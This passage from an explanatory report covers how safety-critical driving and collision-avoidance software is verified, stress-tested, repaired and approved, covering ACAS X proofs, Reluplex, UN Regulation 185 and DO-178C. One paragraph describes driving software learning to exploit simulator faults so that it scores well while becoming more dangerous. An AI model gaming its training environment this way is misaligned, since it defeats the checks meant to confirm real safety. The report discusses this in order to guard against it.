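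The proof relies on the assumptions that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the pilot who receives the advisory accelerates up or down at no less than a set rate until reaching the advised vertical speed. One version includes a delay before the pilot responds.

Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude, 10,000 feet apart and closing at 800 feet per second. They will be within 500 feet horizontally after 11.9 seconds, so one has to climb at least 100 feet by then. ACAS X issues an instruction to climb at 25 feet per second, and the aircraft accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared. If the pilot responds after five seconds, the aircraft has climbed about 133 feet by the 11.9-second mark. If the pilot takes seven seconds, it has climbed only 83 feet and there is a near mid-air collision. A proof that assumes a five-second delay does not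 rule this out.

Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe regions with the advice from an ACAS X prototype and found situations where the advice was outside those regions. In some of these, a later change of advice could still have kept the aircraft apart. The comparison gave the designers specific cases to examine, so the proof also helped find possible faults.

Many of the failures that Lee and colleagues found with adaptive stress testing involved turns or sudden climbs and descents by both aircraft, which the proof's assumptions exclude. Their search could explore only a tiny fraction of those manoeuvres. The proof and the search therefore complement each other, but finding no failures with one does not make up for the limits of the other.

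Other proofs concern neural networks that approximate the advisory table. In *Reluplex*, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, the version for drones. They proved that, within certain ranges of distance and speed, 42 of the networks never indicate that there is no conflict when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. They also found an input that made one network break a different rule. Each proof covers a single decision by the network rather than a whole encounter.

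### Repairing the cause and not just the test

Once engineers believe a failure is real, they need to find its cause. They can replay the run, replacing the output of one part of the system at a time with perfect information. If the car succeeds when the planner receives the pedestrian's true position, perception was at fault. The model car, for example, succeeded when it was given the true positions of its obstacles. This method is harder to use with an end-to-end network, which has no clear boundary between perception and planning.

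Developers can also recreate failures from the road in simulation. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a learned simulator that starts from a recording made shortly before the failure, so that the software has time to notice the danger and respond. Engineers can use it to check whether the failure recurs after they change the software. The project also retrained driving software in the simulator, and road testers reported better driving, but there are no published figures for the improvement.

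Engineers may be able to fix a fault in ordinary code by correcting a few lines, as Kim and colleagues did with four faults in Apollo. When the fault is in a neural network, they usually retrain the network with added examples, which can change its behaviour in unrelated situations. Some of the evidence that the simulator matches the real car may then no longer apply.

A repair can also fit the test too closely. In one unsafe GoMentum case, the pedestrian walked 4.5 metres and hesitated for 2.67 seconds. A rule that made the car wait for anyone who stopped for 2.6 to 2.7 seconds could pass that test, but the car might still hit someone who stopped for 2.4 seconds. A network trained repeatedly on one scenario can learn a similarly narrow rule.

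Software can also learn to exploit errors in the simulator. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) describes a fault in simulated traffic that would reward a car for not stopping at intersections. Training that car to have fewer simulated collisions could make it more dangerous on the road. Fixing a failure that occurs only in simulation carries a similar risk. Retraining the end-to-end model car to pass the difficult track in simulation might have made it drive worse on the real track, where it had no failures.

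After a repair, engineers should rerun the original scenario, then vary its timing, positions and speeds. They also need to repeat the whole search on the new version, because the same violation may have a second cause, as Waymo found after its school bus fix. They can use differential stress testing to look for failures that the repair introduced. They should also retest ordinary scenarios, because a repair can make a car too cautious, for example by making it stop for every distant pedestrian.

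Testing in random scenarios shows whether the failure has become rarer overall. If the car failed in 2% of these scenarios before the repair, engineers would need to run about 1,500 new ones without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is now below 0.2%.

*Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, uses pairs of routes to test whether a skill carries over to new situations. One route in each pair resembles the training data, and the other has the same location and traffic but one deliberate change. Software that passes the first and fails the second has probably learned the route rather than the skill. *Fail2Drive* runs in a simulator and does not claim that its results transfer directly to the road.

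At least some test scenarios should stay hidden from the engineers who make the repairs. Even a hidden set loses its value if a developer keeps submitting new versions until one passes. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 bad versions passes is 64%. A developer that has used up a hidden set this way needs a new one.

### What approval bodies require

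As of December 2026, the main approval systems for automated cars and airliner software appear to accept adversarial search as evidence without specifically requiring it.

A United Nations forum adopted the newest rules for cars, UN Regulation 185, on 24 June 2026. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the regulation should take effect in January 2027. It is part of a 1958 agreement on vehicle approval, and it will apply in every member country that does not opt out, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

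A draft approved earlier in the year required an automated car to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft also required the manufacturer to submit a safety case, have its safety management audited and show that its simulators and other test methods were credible.

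Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the adopted regulation's provisions on testing. Manufacturers must explain how they generate and select scenarios, including critical situations and system faults, and use appropriate techniques to explore the range of conditions. They must also set coverage measures and targets. The quoted provisions don't mention adversarial search. It would be one way to explore the conditions, but random sampling or a fixed grid might also satisfy that requirement.

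Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in emphasising that requirement. It goes too far when it says that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation, because assessors have to consider the combined results from simulation, test tracks and real roads.

Assessors can also run their own tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) discusses a parallel set of global rules, under which authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or extra tests. Proposed guidance for the UN regulation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors choose conditions outside those the car is designed for, and use simulation where it is suitable. Manufacturers will find it harder to tailor a repair to the test if they do not know the exact scenarios in advance. A June 2026 proposal for the parallel rules, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026),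 would require manufacturers to document the limits of every simulator they use.

The European Union already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex. They cover the manufacturer's safety management, the traffic scenarios that authorities should consider, and criteria for judging simulation results. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026. As under the UN regulation, a manufacturer could submit an adversarial search as part of its evidence.

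The United States is outside the 1958 agreement, so Regulation 185 does not bind it. American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and they do not need federal approval before selling a model. NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall afterwards, as it did with Waymo. The United States does belong to the separate 1998 agreement that covers the parallel global rules, but those rules have no force there unless the government adopts them into American law. States can add conditions, and California requires permits for testing and deploying driverless cars. The federal system does not require a company to run an adversarial search before launch.

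Airliner software needs approval before deployment. Under DO-178C, the more serious the consequences of a failure, the more evidence the developer has to provide. For the most critical software, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program brakes only when an object is both detected and in the car's path, engineers need three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. These tests check the logic in the code but do not search for dangerous sequences of events.

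DO-333, a supplement to the standard, allows formal proof to replace some tests. Adversarial search has no equivalent supplement. It contributed to the case for ACAS X, but a developer who wanted to use it in place of a required test would have to persuade the regulator that it meets the same objective.
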